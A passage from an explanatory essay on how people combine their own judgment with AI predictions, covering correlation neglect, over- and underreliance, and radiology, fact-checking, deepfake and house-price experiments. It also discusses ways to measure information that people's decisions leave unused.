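With these numbers, the doctor's error behaves like the AI's error plus an unrelated error with a variance of 3. The doctor's estimate is a noisier version of the AI's, so the best policy is to copy the AI, which gives an error variance of 1.

A doctor who still uses 0.8 has a variance of 1.12 and is underrelying on the AI. An analyst who assumes independent errors would calculate a best weight of 0.8 and conclude that this doctor weighs the AI perfectly. The only sign of a problem would be that the squared errors average 1.12 instead of the expected 0.8. The same analyst would conclude that a doctor who uses 0.95 is overrelying on the AI. That doctor's variance is only 1.0075, and following the analyst's advice to cut the weight to 0.8 would raise it to 1.12.

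An analyst without unaided judgments might try to infer the weight from how closely the final errors track the AI's. This works if the errors are independent, because the covariance between the final error and the AI's error then equals $w$. In the overlapping case, that covariance is 1 whatever weight the doctor uses, so every doctor would appear to be copying the AI.

Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. It made the doctor underrely on the AI here, but it can also cause overreliance. Suppose a weaker AI has an error variance of 16 and uses only part of what the doctor has already seen, so that the covariance of their errors is 4. The best weight on this AI is zero. A doctor who assumes independence gives it 4/(16 + 4) = 0.2, which raises their error variance from 4 to 4.48. In general, when two estimates share errors, someone who neglects the overlap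 gives too much weight to the less accurate one.

### How much overlap is too much

In their Bayesian framework, Amin and colleagues work out when AI advice helps someone who neglects correlation. In their model, the world contains many small, independent clues about the state. The person averages some of them and the AI averages some, and a few may be the same. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has:

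$$\lambda = \frac{\text{clues that both have}}{\text{clues that the AI has}} = \frac{\text{covariance of their errors}}{\text{variance of the person's errors}}$$

In the tumour example with a covariance of 1, the overlap is only 1/4, even though the doctor has nothing to add to the AI's prediction. The AI is four times as precise as the doctor (precision is 1 divided by the variance), so it has four times as many clues. These include all of the doctor's clues, which make up a quarter of the total.

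Amin and colleagues prove that the benefit of showing someone an AI's estimate is the improvement they could get from using it perfectly, minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. The possible improvement is closely related to the complementary information value, which is the rise in potential payoff from adding a signal to the information already in a person's decisions. For the doctor with the accurate AI, perfect use would cut the squared error by 3, from 4 to 1. Giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.12, for a net gain of 2.88. With the weaker AI, the possible improvement is zero and the penalty is 0.48, so the doctor would be better off not seeing the estimate.

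If the overlap is below one half, even a very weak AI helps a person who neglects correlation. Above one half, the AI helps only if it is precise enough to outweigh the double-counting. If it is more precise still, it does better alone than with the person's adjustments. Suppose the prior is as informative as the person's own evidence and the overlap is two-thirds. By their formulas, the AI then helps only once it is at least two-thirds as precise as the person, and it does better alone once it is about 1.1 times as precise. The two do best together only in this narrow range, which disappears when the overlap reaches three-quarters.

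Amin and colleagues overstate their case, even in their own model, when they conclude that automation is inevitable as AI improves unless people learn to account for the overlap. The AI can only use clues it has access to, which may limit how precise it can become. With a flat prior and an overlap of a quarter, the AI has to be about 2.7 times as precise as the person before it does better alone than the person does with its help. If the available data could never make it more than twice as precise, the person with the AI would remain the best option.

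### Radiologists who count the same shadow twice

When people estimate probabilities, correlation neglect can also make them too certain. Suppose half of all patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow on a scan and puts the chance of disease at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also gives 80%. If the two had independent evidence, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%, but if the AI has detected the same shadow, the chance is still 80%.

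In their radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals and CheXpert, an AI published in 2019 that estimates the probability of various chest conditions from an X-ray. They varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and lab results. This gave four conditions, which they used in three versions of the experiment:

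- 159 radiologists read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and saw each patient only once.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The last two versions provide an unaided judgment for each case. The two-week break seems to have worked, because radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's estimate when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

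Seeing the AI's probabilities moved radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, so they clearly paid attention to it. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict on average, but seeing the AI's probabilities brought no such benefit, because it improved estimates in some cases and worsened them in others. The AI helped when it was almost certain that a condition was absent. It did harm when it was uncertain, or when the radiologist had already been confident that the condition was absent.

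Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting the AI can't cause this harm by itself. Someone who weighs their own evidence correctly, and whose only mistake is to give the AI too little weight, never does worse for seeing its prediction. They adjust their judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so if the AI changes their decision, it would have changed a rational agent's decision too. Someone who neglects the overlap can adjust too far, or even in the wrong direction.

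To measure the two errors, Agarwal and colleagues used a model that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. It works with log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, because independent pieces of evidence then add up:

$$\text{log odds with AI} = b \times \text{AI's evidence} + d \times \text{log odds without AI}$$

For a rational agent, $b$ and $d$ are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to the person's own evidence. If $b$ is less than $d$, the person gives the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment.

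Nobody can observe how much evidence each AI prediction adds, so the researchers estimated it with gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. They trained the trees to predict the specialists' verdict from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones. Because a radiologist may read the same scan slightly differently on another day, the researchers also used other radiologists' readings of the case to correct for this noise.

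They then compared three versions of the model. In one, radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. In the other two, they account for the overlap, either for the condition in question alone or across all conditions. The independent version fitted far better, with a misfit score of 3.25 compared with 32.22 and 29.27. Its estimates were 0.26 for $b$ and 0.88 for $d$, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and did not discount it for overlap.

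### Two errors that partly cancel

To see how these errors interact, suppose 15% of patients have a condition, which is about the average in the experiment. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates 20%, and the AI gives 40%. Because 40% is above the 15% base rate, it is evidence for the condition, and a radiologist who treated it as independent of their own reading would multiply their odds by about 3.8. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would arrive at 29%. If the AI's prediction reflects only the same shadow, the correct estimate is still 20%.

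A radiologist who gave the AI its full weight but still neglected the overlap would have reached 49%. Underweighting the AI therefore offset most of the double-counting, and a course that only taught radiologists to trust the AI more would make this estimate worse.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* makes the same general point that too little trust can compensate for correlation neglect, so the best level of trust depends on the AI and the task. The study separates the two errors by observing the same workers with different AIs. It applies this method to ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbots raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave them only about a quarter of the ideal weight. Correcting people's trust would add about 2.6 points with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but almost nothing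 with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

### How firm the radiology diagnosis is

The estimates assume that a radiologist's unaided probabilities reflect all the information that the radiologist's reading shares with the AI's. If they leave some out, the model's estimate of how much the AI adds would be wrong. The researchers also chose this method of comparing models after registering their analysis plan.

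Whether the AI looks better than the radiologists depends on what counts as correct. It was more accurate than 78% of them when judged against the specialists' verdict, but only 43% when judged against the average opinion of the other participants who had the clinical history. The second standard may favour the radiologists, because they probably share some of each other's mistakes, and the pattern of help and harm still appeared under it. But if the AI was less accurate than the specialists' verdict suggests, the radiologists should have given it less weight.

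The estimates describe a typical radiologist, but individuals varied widely, and 48% did better with the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit. According to *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), those who judged their own ability more accurately benefited more.

People may also change the weight they give an AI as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The radiologists in the CheXpert experiment had only a short introduction to the AI, including 50 practice examples, so their weights may be weak evidence of how they would use it after a year.

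### When to show the prediction

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and the AI should mostly handle separate cases instead of working on the same ones. For each value of the AI's probability, they calculated whether to leave the case to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and that the AI is free.

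For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Seeing the prediction helps radiologists when the AI is confident, but the AI does even better alone in those cases. Radiologists do better without the prediction when the AI is uncertain. If they used the AI's information perfectly, showing it to them would be the best choice in many more cases.

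This calculation assumes radiologists would behave the same under the new system. But if they knew the AI had already dealt with all the easy cases, they might become more suspicious of each scan or read it more carefully.

### Choosing a workflow without diagnosing the bias

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) proposes a method that allows for such changes and doesn't require diagnosing people's biases. Researchers show people the AI's probability $x$ that a claim is true, then measure $V(x)$, the share of claims people classify correctly at each value of $x$. The AI alone would be right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. People should decide when $V(x)$ is higher than that probability, and the AI should decide when it is lower.

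The researchers tried this on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with help from GPT-4o's probabilities, which the researchers had calibrated beforehand. Participants could look things up online, and they earned more for accurate answers.

People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. But the curve shows that they did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and better in between. At a probability of 50%, where the AI is no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time.

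The curve also bends upwards, so it is best to show people the AI's exact probability. Their estimated accuracy is 73% when they see a probability of 24%, 64% when they see 57%, and 79% when they see 81%. In a mixture of 24% and 81% cases that averages 57%, people would get about 76% right if they saw each case's probability, but 64% if they saw only the average.

The researchers used the curve to predict accuracy under other workflows, then tested five workflows on 2,000 new people in September 2024. The prediction for the workflow in the top row is the accuracy in the original experiment.

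| Workflow | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see only a low, middle or high probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |

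The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results, and the best workflows with and without automation performed about as well as expected. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest improved accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. People were useful mainly because they could handle cases where the AI was unsure.

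### The assumption behind the curve

The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, not on the policy for deciding what to show them. If people see 70%, for example, their accuracy must be the same whether the AI's estimate was 70% or the 70% is an average of cases at 50% and 90%.

This fails if people and the AI rely on the same evidence. In the extreme case, where a person knows exactly what the AI knows, the person is right half the time if both are truly at 50%. But if the displayed 50% averages cases where the AI is certain one way or the other, the person is right every time. Amin and colleagues object that the assumption will usually fail in the situations where overlap matters.

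The experiment showed a mild failure of this kind. People without the AI did 1.6 points better than the curve predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for them. But people's probabilities correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), so the method's success here is weak evidence that it would work in radiology, where the radiologist and the AI look at the same image. Testing a new workflow directly would be safer there than relying on a curve from the old one.

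If the assumption does hold, researchers can reuse the curve when the AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, which judged 86.4% of statements correctly with web search. The best workflow would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. Showing people the AI's probability and letting them decide everything would lower accuracy to 83.0%. Even the 0.4-point gain may be an overestimate, because 12 of the 20 apparent AI mistakes that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

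### Distrust of the AI or overconfidence in oneself

People who can see an AI's probability and still do worse than the AI are giving it too little weight. The curve doesn't show why, because $V(x)$ could look the same whether they underestimate the AI or overestimate their own evidence.

The fact-checkers' own probabilities suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. To test this, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the quality of the fact-checkers' own evidence from the cases judged without the AI. They then calculated how strongly a rational agent would respond to that evidence and to the AI's probability. The fact-checkers responded far too strongly to their own evidence and only slightly too weakly to the AI. Correcting only the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, correcting only the underreaction to the AI would raise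 it by 0.1, and using both their own evidence and the AI's probability perfectly would raise it by 2.2.

The researchers fitted the same kind of log-odds model as in the radiology experiment and found that the fact-checkers gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6, compared with the radiologists' 0.26 and 0.88. Both groups gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment, but the fact-checkers mainly overestimated their own evidence, while the radiologists mainly underestimated the AI's. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may trust outside advice but misjudge their own abilities. That is plausible, though the two experiments also differed in the task, the AI and the method of estimation.

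An AI can also affect people's judgment by changing how hard they work. Fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was certain than when it was 50%, which may be a sensible way to save effort. Overall, seeing the AI's probabilities reduced their time and their use of outside sources by 9% to 11%. The quality of their own evidence barely changed, except when the AI gave a statement less than a 25% chance of being true. For those statements, people's own evidence pointed to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often than it did without the AI.

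## Information the decisions leave unused

A doctor who gives the AI the right weight can still waste other information, for instance by noticing that a scan is blurred and then forgetting about it. Guo and colleagues proposed a way to measure this waste in 2024 and have since developed it. They treat a person's decisions as a signal, give that signal to a rational agent, and calculate how much better the agent could perform with another piece of information.

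### Poor use and missing information

Suppose a doctor gives half of their patients a 95% chance of having a disease and the other half a 5% chance. Of the patients rated at 95%, 70% have the disease, as do 30% of those rated at 5%. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, the doctor earns an average of 0.7275 per patient, less than the 0.75 they would earn by reporting 50% every time. The doctor's reports still contain useful information, even though the realised payoff makes them look worthless. A rational agent who saw only these reports, and knew how they relate to the outcomes, would change 95% to 70% and 5% to 30% and earn 0.79.

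Write $B$ for the realised payoff, $D$ for the person's decisions, $V$ for some other signal, and $R^{*}(\cdot)$ for the any-answer potential with the signals in brackets. The payoff gap then has two parts:

$$R^{*}(D \cup V) - B = \underbrace{R^{*}(D) - B}_{\text{poor use}} + \underbrace{R^{*}(D \cup V) - R^{*}(D)}_{\text{missing information}}$$

The second part is the complementary information value of $V$. The overconfident doctor loses 0.0625 points per patient through poor use, which less extreme probabilities would recover without new information. If a blood test would let the agent score 0.85 instead of 0.79, the test has a complementary information value of 0.06.

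Wu and colleagues introduced this split for experiments with charts. They call the loss from poor use "optimization loss" and the loss from missing information "belief loss". The second name reflects the fact that someone who can't tell two charts apart forms the same belief about both.

Guo and colleagues estimate the complementary information value as follows:

1. Collect records of the decision, the other signal and the outcome.
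2. Train one model to predict the outcome from the decision alone, and another to predict it from the decision and the signal together.
3. For each record, find the action with the highest expected payoff according to each model.
4. Score both actions against the actual outcome and subtract one score from the other.
5. Average the differences over all records.

The models need the same checks for overfitting and calibration as any estimate of the potential payoff.

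The method assumes that any information people use will eventually show up as variation in their decisions. If a signal adds little to the decisions, either it is irrelevant to the outcome or the decisions already reflect it (or something equivalent). If it adds a lot, the person could in theory earn more by using it.

The meaning of the result depends on which decisions the analyst uses. In the tumour example with independent errors, the AI's estimate could cut the doctor's squared error from 4 to 0.8, so its value over the *unaided* judgments is 3.2. This measures how much the AI could help. If the doctor then gives the AI a weight of 0.95, its value over the *final* answers is only 0.1125, which is the part of that help the doctor has not yet gained.

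Amin and colleagues measure how much the AI adds to everything the person knows, including knowledge that doesn't affect their decisions. If a doctor notices a symptom and disregards it, their measure counts the symptom as information the doctor already has, while Guo and colleagues' measure counts it as unused. The second measure is easier to estimate because it relies on recorded decisions rather than unrecorded observations.

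### Overuse without a trace

To apply the method to all 200 cases in the running example, we need two more assumptions. First, 40 of the 100 agreements are also unusual cases, and the shared answer is right in 90% of these too. Second, every answer is equally reliable whether it is "disease" or "healthy".

A doctor who always copies the AI earns 150 points. A rational agent who sees only this doctor's decisions also earns 150, since each decision is right three times out of four. Showing the agent the AI's answers as well doesn't raise its score, because they are identical to the decisions. The score rises to 166 only if the agent also sees both the doctor's unaided judgment and the type of case. If nobody recorded these, the doctor appears to have used all the available information.

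The next table gives the points available to the rational agent for this doctor and five others. Each column adds a signal to those in the previous column.

| Doctor | Decisions alone | With the AI's answer | With the type of case | With the unaided judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the AI | 150 | 150 | 150 | 166 |
| Never follows the AI | 130 | 150 | 166 | 166 |
| Trusting doctor | 154 | 154 | 154 | 166 |
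| Sceptical doctor | 154 | 154 | 166 | 166 |
| Person B | 142 | 150 | 156.4 | 166 |
| Best policy | 166 | 166 | 166 | 166 |

The sceptical doctor follows the AI too rarely, but the AI's answer alone can't be used to improve this doctor's decisions. The doctor is right in 32 of the 60 cases where they reject the AI's answer, so an agent who can't see the type of case does best to leave those decisions unchanged. If the agent can also see the type of case, it reverses the 20 rejections in routine cases and gains 12 points.

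The same two signals add nothing for the trusting doctor. An analyst can infer a doctor's own answer when the doctor rejects a yes-or-no answer from the AI, but not when the doctor ends up agreeing with it. Without unaided judgments, the analyst can therefore detect underuse in this example but not overuse. A survey of many doctors based on such records could find widespread underuse simply because the records don't reveal overuse.

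A doctor can rely too much on the AI even when the AI's answer has positive value. Suppose a doctor follows the AI in 50 of the 60 routine disagreements and all 40 unusual ones, a reliance rate of 90%. The AI's answer would add 6 points to this doctor's decisions, because the AI was right in 8 of the 10 cases where the doctor rejected its answer. But the doctor scores 22 points below the best policy on the disagreements, and 16 of those points are lost by following the AI in unusual cases.

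None of the doctors in the table shows any loss from poor use. When answers are yes or no and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an agent with the decisions alone can do nothing but reverse them, which helps only if a person is wrong more than half the time.

### Signals that are useful only together

For the doctor who copies the AI, the unaided judgment adds nothing by itself. The AI is right in 60% of the cases where the doctor's own answer differed from it, so the agent still follows the AI. The type of case also adds nothing by itself, because the AI is right in 48 of the 80 unusual cases, counting those where the doctor's own answer matched the AI's. Together, the two signals add 16 points, but an analyst who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither was worth collecting.

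Guo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the signals are two coin flips and the state is whether they differ. One flip alone is useless for predicting the state, but both together determine it. They divide the credit between signals using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much each signal adds across every possible order of adding them. In the running example, each signal adds 0 if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 8.

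They also offer a faster method that starts with the most valuable signal and keeps adding the next most valuable. This method would fail in the running example, because both signals look worthless at the first step and whichever was added second would be credited with all the value. Neither method can evaluate a signal that is missing from the data.

### Deepfakes

The largest set of decisions Guo and his co-authors have analysed this way comes from *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021). People watched ten-second videos of unknown actors and reported how confident they were that each was a deepfake, a video in which software has altered or replaced someone's face. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their answer. The AI classified 80% of the 50 main videos correctly. Paid participants recruited through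 the website Prolific were right 66% of the time at first and 73% after seeing the estimate.

The answers given before and after AI advice come from an experiment with 9,492 participants, of whom 304 came from Prolific. Guo and colleagues instead describe the participants as 5,524 people recruited on Prolific. According to Groh and colleagues, those 5,524 people found the study's website on their own and, in a separate experiment, compared pairs of videos without any AI.

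The analysis takes the full information to be the AI's predictions, people's answers before and after seeing them, and seven features that the original researchers had labelled by hand. It then asks what share of the possible gain over having no information each set of answers contains:

| Answers | Share of the available information value |
|---|---|
| AI's predictions | about 65% |
| People without the AI | about 15% |
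| People with the AI | about 30% |

These shares are much lower than the accuracy rates because the payoff is based on squared error. If half the videos are fake, someone who is right with probability $p$ and reports exactly that confidence earns $(p - 0.5)^2$ more than someone who always reports 50%. Someone with perfect knowledge earns 0.25 more. An accuracy of 66% is therefore worth about 10% of perfect knowledge, 73% is worth 21%, and 80% is worth 36%. At the same accuracy, someone whose confidence varies sensibly from video to video earns more.

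I don't think the figures support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that people were "simply relying on AI predictions without processing the information contained in them". It seems more likely that most people usually kept their own answers. If they had copied the AI's predictions, their final answers would have contained 65% of the value, as the predictions did. Their answers contained about 30%, so the predictions could have added at least another 35% of the total. Groh and colleagues also report that participants changed their answer in only 24% of trials and took a median of 3 seconds to consider the AI's estimate.

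Some participants followed the AI when they shouldn't have. The experiment also included deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un, to which the AI gave only an 8% and a 2% chance of being fake. After participants saw these estimates, the share who spotted the fake fell from 70% to 55% for Putin and from 56% to 34% for Kim. The main analysis excludes these videos. If such cases were more common, the same people could have left much of the AI's information unused overall while overrelying on it when it was confidently wrong.

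The 30% may also understate what individuals took from the AI, because the analysis pools everyone's answers. Suppose half the participants copy the AI and half ignore it. An agent who sees an answer of 80% can't tell which kind of person gave it, so the pooled answers contain much less information than the copiers' answers alone. The AI's 65% could be too high because, with only 50 videos, a particular prediction may occur just once and so identify the video, which is a form of overfitting.

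The hand-labelled features show what people could have paid more attention to. Knowing whether a face flickers would add more to people's unaided answers than any other feature, but it would add the least to the AI's predictions. People did not overlook flickering, since recruited participants were 24 percentage points more accurate on videos with a flickering face. A feature can therefore have high complementary value even when people respond to it strongly, if they should respond more strongly still. Seeing the AI's predictions slightly reduced the unused value of this feature and barely changed it for the others.

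### Value in a single case

The complementary information value is an average over all cases, but a signal can help in some cases and not in others. Guo and colleagues therefore define a per-case version, which is the expected gain from a signal among cases where the signal takes a particular value.

When the agent sees the AI's answer and the type of case as well as the answer of the doctor who never follows the AI, it makes 36 more correct decisions than the doctor in the 120 routine cases, a value of 0.3 points per case. In the 80 unusual cases the agent keeps the doctor's answer, so the value is zero. The global value is the average over all 200 cases, which is 0.18 points.

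The definition also covers wrong information. If someone mislabels the unusual cases as routine, the agent will follow the AI on those cases and get 16 more wrong. That false label has a value of −0.2 per case.

This makes it possible to design explanations that show people what they are missing. SHAP, a common kind of explanation, uses the Shapley value to divide an AI's prediction among the features of a case, showing how much each one raised or lowered it. Guo and colleagues propose a version that divides up the prediction's per-case value instead, so a feature scores highly if it gives the prediction useful information that people's decisions lack. *ComplLLM* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, training them to find signals that complement existing decisions. For a clinician, these signals might be facts about the patient that don't fit the current recommendation.

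### House prices

Guo and colleagues tested the global value and the new explanations in an online experiment with 421 people in the United States. Each participant guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised the guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. Two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and shown on altered scales, so participants could hardly interpret them.

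About half the participants worked with an AI that used all six features, and the rest worked with one that used only the four features people could understand. The researchers added noise to the six-feature AI's data to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.30% and 14.51% of the sale price. But the six-feature AI could add more to people's own guesses. Used perfectly, it would reduce the average error by 4.61 percentage points beyond what a rational agent could achieve from those guesses alone, compared with 2.00 points for the four-feature AI.

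Participants saw no explanation, a SHAP explanation, or a SHAP explanation that highlighted the features with high complementary value. The table shows how much the AI reduced people's average error, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Explanation | Six-feature AI | Four-feature AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) |
| SHAP | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) |
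| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |
| All participants | 6.24 (5.99 to 6.50) | 5.96 (5.68 to 6.24) |

The researchers had predicted that the six-feature AI would help more. Overall it did, by 0.28 points, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple tests). Without highlights, the four-feature AI did slightly better. The six-feature AI had a visible advantage only when highlights showed people where the extra information was.

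With the six-feature AI, highlights reduced the error by 1.06 points more than SHAP alone (p = 0.002). This is a small effect, about $2,100 on a $200,000 house, or 0.16 standard deviations. People's final guesses were typically about as far from the AI's predictions as when they had no explanation, so they did not improve simply by copying it. With the four-feature AI, people who saw highlights improved less than those who saw SHAP alone or no explanation. The highlights may have drawn their attention to features they had already taken into account.

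The p-values are probably too low. They match a calculation that treats every house as a separate observation, although each person priced 12 houses. If one person's improvements on any two houses had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 45% larger, and the corrected p-value for highlights would rise from 0.002 to about 0.07.

Both AIs helped people by more than their complementary value. This was possible because complementary value measures what an AI adds for an agent who already makes the best use of people's guesses, and the participants were far from doing that. The four-feature AI provided only 2.00 points of new information, so at least 4 of the roughly 6 points of improvement must have come from better use of information already in people's guesses. An analyst who chose between AIs on complementary value alone would miss most of this benefit.

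Guo and colleagues also compared four tasks using data collected by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which 1,088 people answered questions before and after seeing an AI's answer. The table shows the AI's value over the unaided answers and the actual reduction in squared error.

| Task | AI's complementary value | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
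| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

They conclude that the value predicts the improvement. It does for art and sarcasm, but the AI helped more than twice as much with cities as with the census, even though it had less to add with cities. Four tasks are too few to show how closely the amount an AI could contribute is related to the amount people take from it.

### A high value does not mean underuse

If the AI's estimate would add a lot to someone's final answers, it is tempting to conclude that the person gave it too little weight. The tumour example shows why this doesn't follow. One doctor gives the AI a weight of 0.95 and another gives it 0.65, when the ideal is 0.8. Each doctor's final answer is an exact blend of the AI's estimate and their own, so an agent who knows the doctor's weight can use the final answer and the AI's estimate to work out the unaided judgment. If the AI's estimate is 30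 mm and the overweighting doctor settles on 29.5 mm, the unaided judgment was

$$\frac{29.5 - 0.95 \times 30}{0.05} = 20 \text{ mm}$$

The agent can then reweight the two estimates correctly. This lowers the squared error from 0.9125 to 0.8 for both doctors, so the AI's complementary value is 0.1125 whether the doctor gave it too much weight or too little. The whole loss also counts as missing information, although neither doctor lacked any information.

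In this idealised case, we can still find the direction from how the agent corrects the final answer. For the overweighting doctor, the best estimate is four times the final answer minus three times the AI's estimate, which moves away from the AI's estimate. In the case above, this gives 28 mm instead of 29.5 mm. For the underweighting doctor, the best estimate is 57% of the final answer plus 43% of the AI's estimate, which moves towards the AI's estimate.

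That check fails if the doctors round their answers to the nearest millimetre. Rounding adds an error with a variance of about 1/12, so the agent can no longer recover the unaided judgment exactly. The value of the AI's estimate changes as follows.

| Weight on the AI | Value with exact answers | Value with rounded answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (too high) | 0.1125 | 0.022 |
| 0.80 (ideal) | 0 | 0.025 |
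| 0.65 (too low) | 0.1125 | 0.172 |

With rounding, a very high value points to underweighting, but a low one can't distinguish the ideal doctor from the one who trusts the AI too much. For all three doctors, the best correction now moves the final answer *towards* the AI. The overweighting doctor's answer is nearly a copy of the AI's estimate, and the rounding error is larger than the effect of the doctor's own judgment, so the agent uses the AI's estimate mainly to remove the rounding. An analyst who took this correction as a sign of distrust would advise a doctor who already overweights the AI to rely on it more. Recording the doctor's unaided judgment avoids the problem.

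### What yes-or-no answers hide

The premise that the information people use shows up in their decisions is weakest when they have only a few options. Suppose an AI flags 20 of 100 patients. Twelve of the flagged patients have the disease, and so do 4 of the other 80. A doctor who looks at the flags puts the chance of disease at 40% for flagged patients, which is too low, and at 5% for the rest, which is correct. The doctor diagnoses disease only when the chance is above 50%, so he or she calls all 100 patients healthy and is right about 84 of them.

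A rational agent who sees only those 100 identical answers can't improve on them. With the AI's flags, the agent would diagnose disease in the flagged patients and get 88 right. The 4 points count as missing information, as they would if the doctor had never looked at the flags. If the doctor had reported probabilities instead, the agent would know that a reported "40%" means a 60% chance of disease and could get 88 right from the reports alone. The same 4 points would then count as poor use. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their beliefs, or at least giving them a finer set of options.

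Analysts can create the same problem by simplifying the decisions. In a study of chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues used software to reduce each radiologist's written report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". They found that each of five AIs could add at least 20% of the total available information value to these labels. Some of that information may already have been in the reports. A radiologist might mention a slightly enlarged heart in a report that the software labels "negative", and an AI that detects the enlargement would then appear to add information the radiologist had missed. The method also works with free text, so running it on the full reports would show how much of the added value remains.

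## When a shortfall is the person's error

In the running example, a doctor can count on earning 76 points on the disagreements only by knowing that the AI does badly on unusual cases. Suppose the hospital tells the doctor only that, over the 200 patients, the AI is right 75% of the time and the doctor alone 65%. The doctor then does best by following the AI in every disagreement, which earns 60 points. The 16-point shortfall is not the doctor's fault. The trusting and sceptical doctors each earned 64, so they must have known something about unusual cases that the hospital hadn't told them.

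Hullman and colleagues turn this idea into a criterion for experiments. A study can show that people decided badly only if it gave them enough information for a rational agent to find the best answer. Participants need to know their options, the possible states and how the experiment scores each outcome. They also need enough information about how the signals relate to the states to work out the probability of each state. An experimenter can provide this by stating the base rate, showing past cases with their outcomes, or displaying a signal that already gives those probabilities.

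Feedback after each decision also works, but slowly. The AI is right in 30% of unusual disagreements over the long run, but if the doctor learned the outcomes of ten, the AI would still have about a 15% chance of having been right in at least half of them.

### Where the points go

Participants who have all this information can still lose points at four steps. In the flight-booking example, booking is the better choice when the chance of a delay is below about 36%.

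- Prior loss: the traveller starts from the wrong base rate, for instance by assuming that half of all flights are late when only a fifth are.
- Receiver loss: the traveller misses or misreads the signal, perhaps by taking the AI's confidence in a punctual flight as the chance of a delay.
- Updating loss: the traveller knows the base rate and reads the signal correctly but combines them badly.
- Optimisation loss: the traveller correctly puts the chance of a delay at 30% and still passes up the flight. Slips due to tiredness also belong here.

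Misunderstanding the task can cause any of these, so a test for bias is always partly a test of whether participants understood the instructions. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people see election forecasts and decide whether to vote for their assigned candidate. They earn $0.25 whenever that candidate wins a simulated election. Voting is free and has no effect on the simulation, but the instructions don't make this clear. Because voting doesn't change what participants earn, neither choice can be a mistake. If voting cost $0.25, the best policy would be never to vote, and those who voted would probably be people who thought their vote counted.

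Decisions alone rarely show at which step someone went wrong. Asking people for probabilities as well can isolate optimisation loss, because it shows whether they act on their own beliefs. In the re-arrest experiment, for instance, participants who predicted a re-arrest after putting its chance below 50% made a mistake whatever they knew about the statistical tool, as long as they understood that they were paid for accuracy.

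### Accepting more wrong advice and earning more

Hullman and colleagues use another imaginary experiment to show how a study can go wrong. Five hundred people each decide whether to book 20 flights. Everyone sees the flight's details, the AI's prediction and its confidence, and one group also sees an explanation of the prediction. Participants start with $10 and lose $0.50 for each late flight they book and each punctual flight they pass up. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. The group with explanations follows wrong predictions more often, and the imagined researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance.

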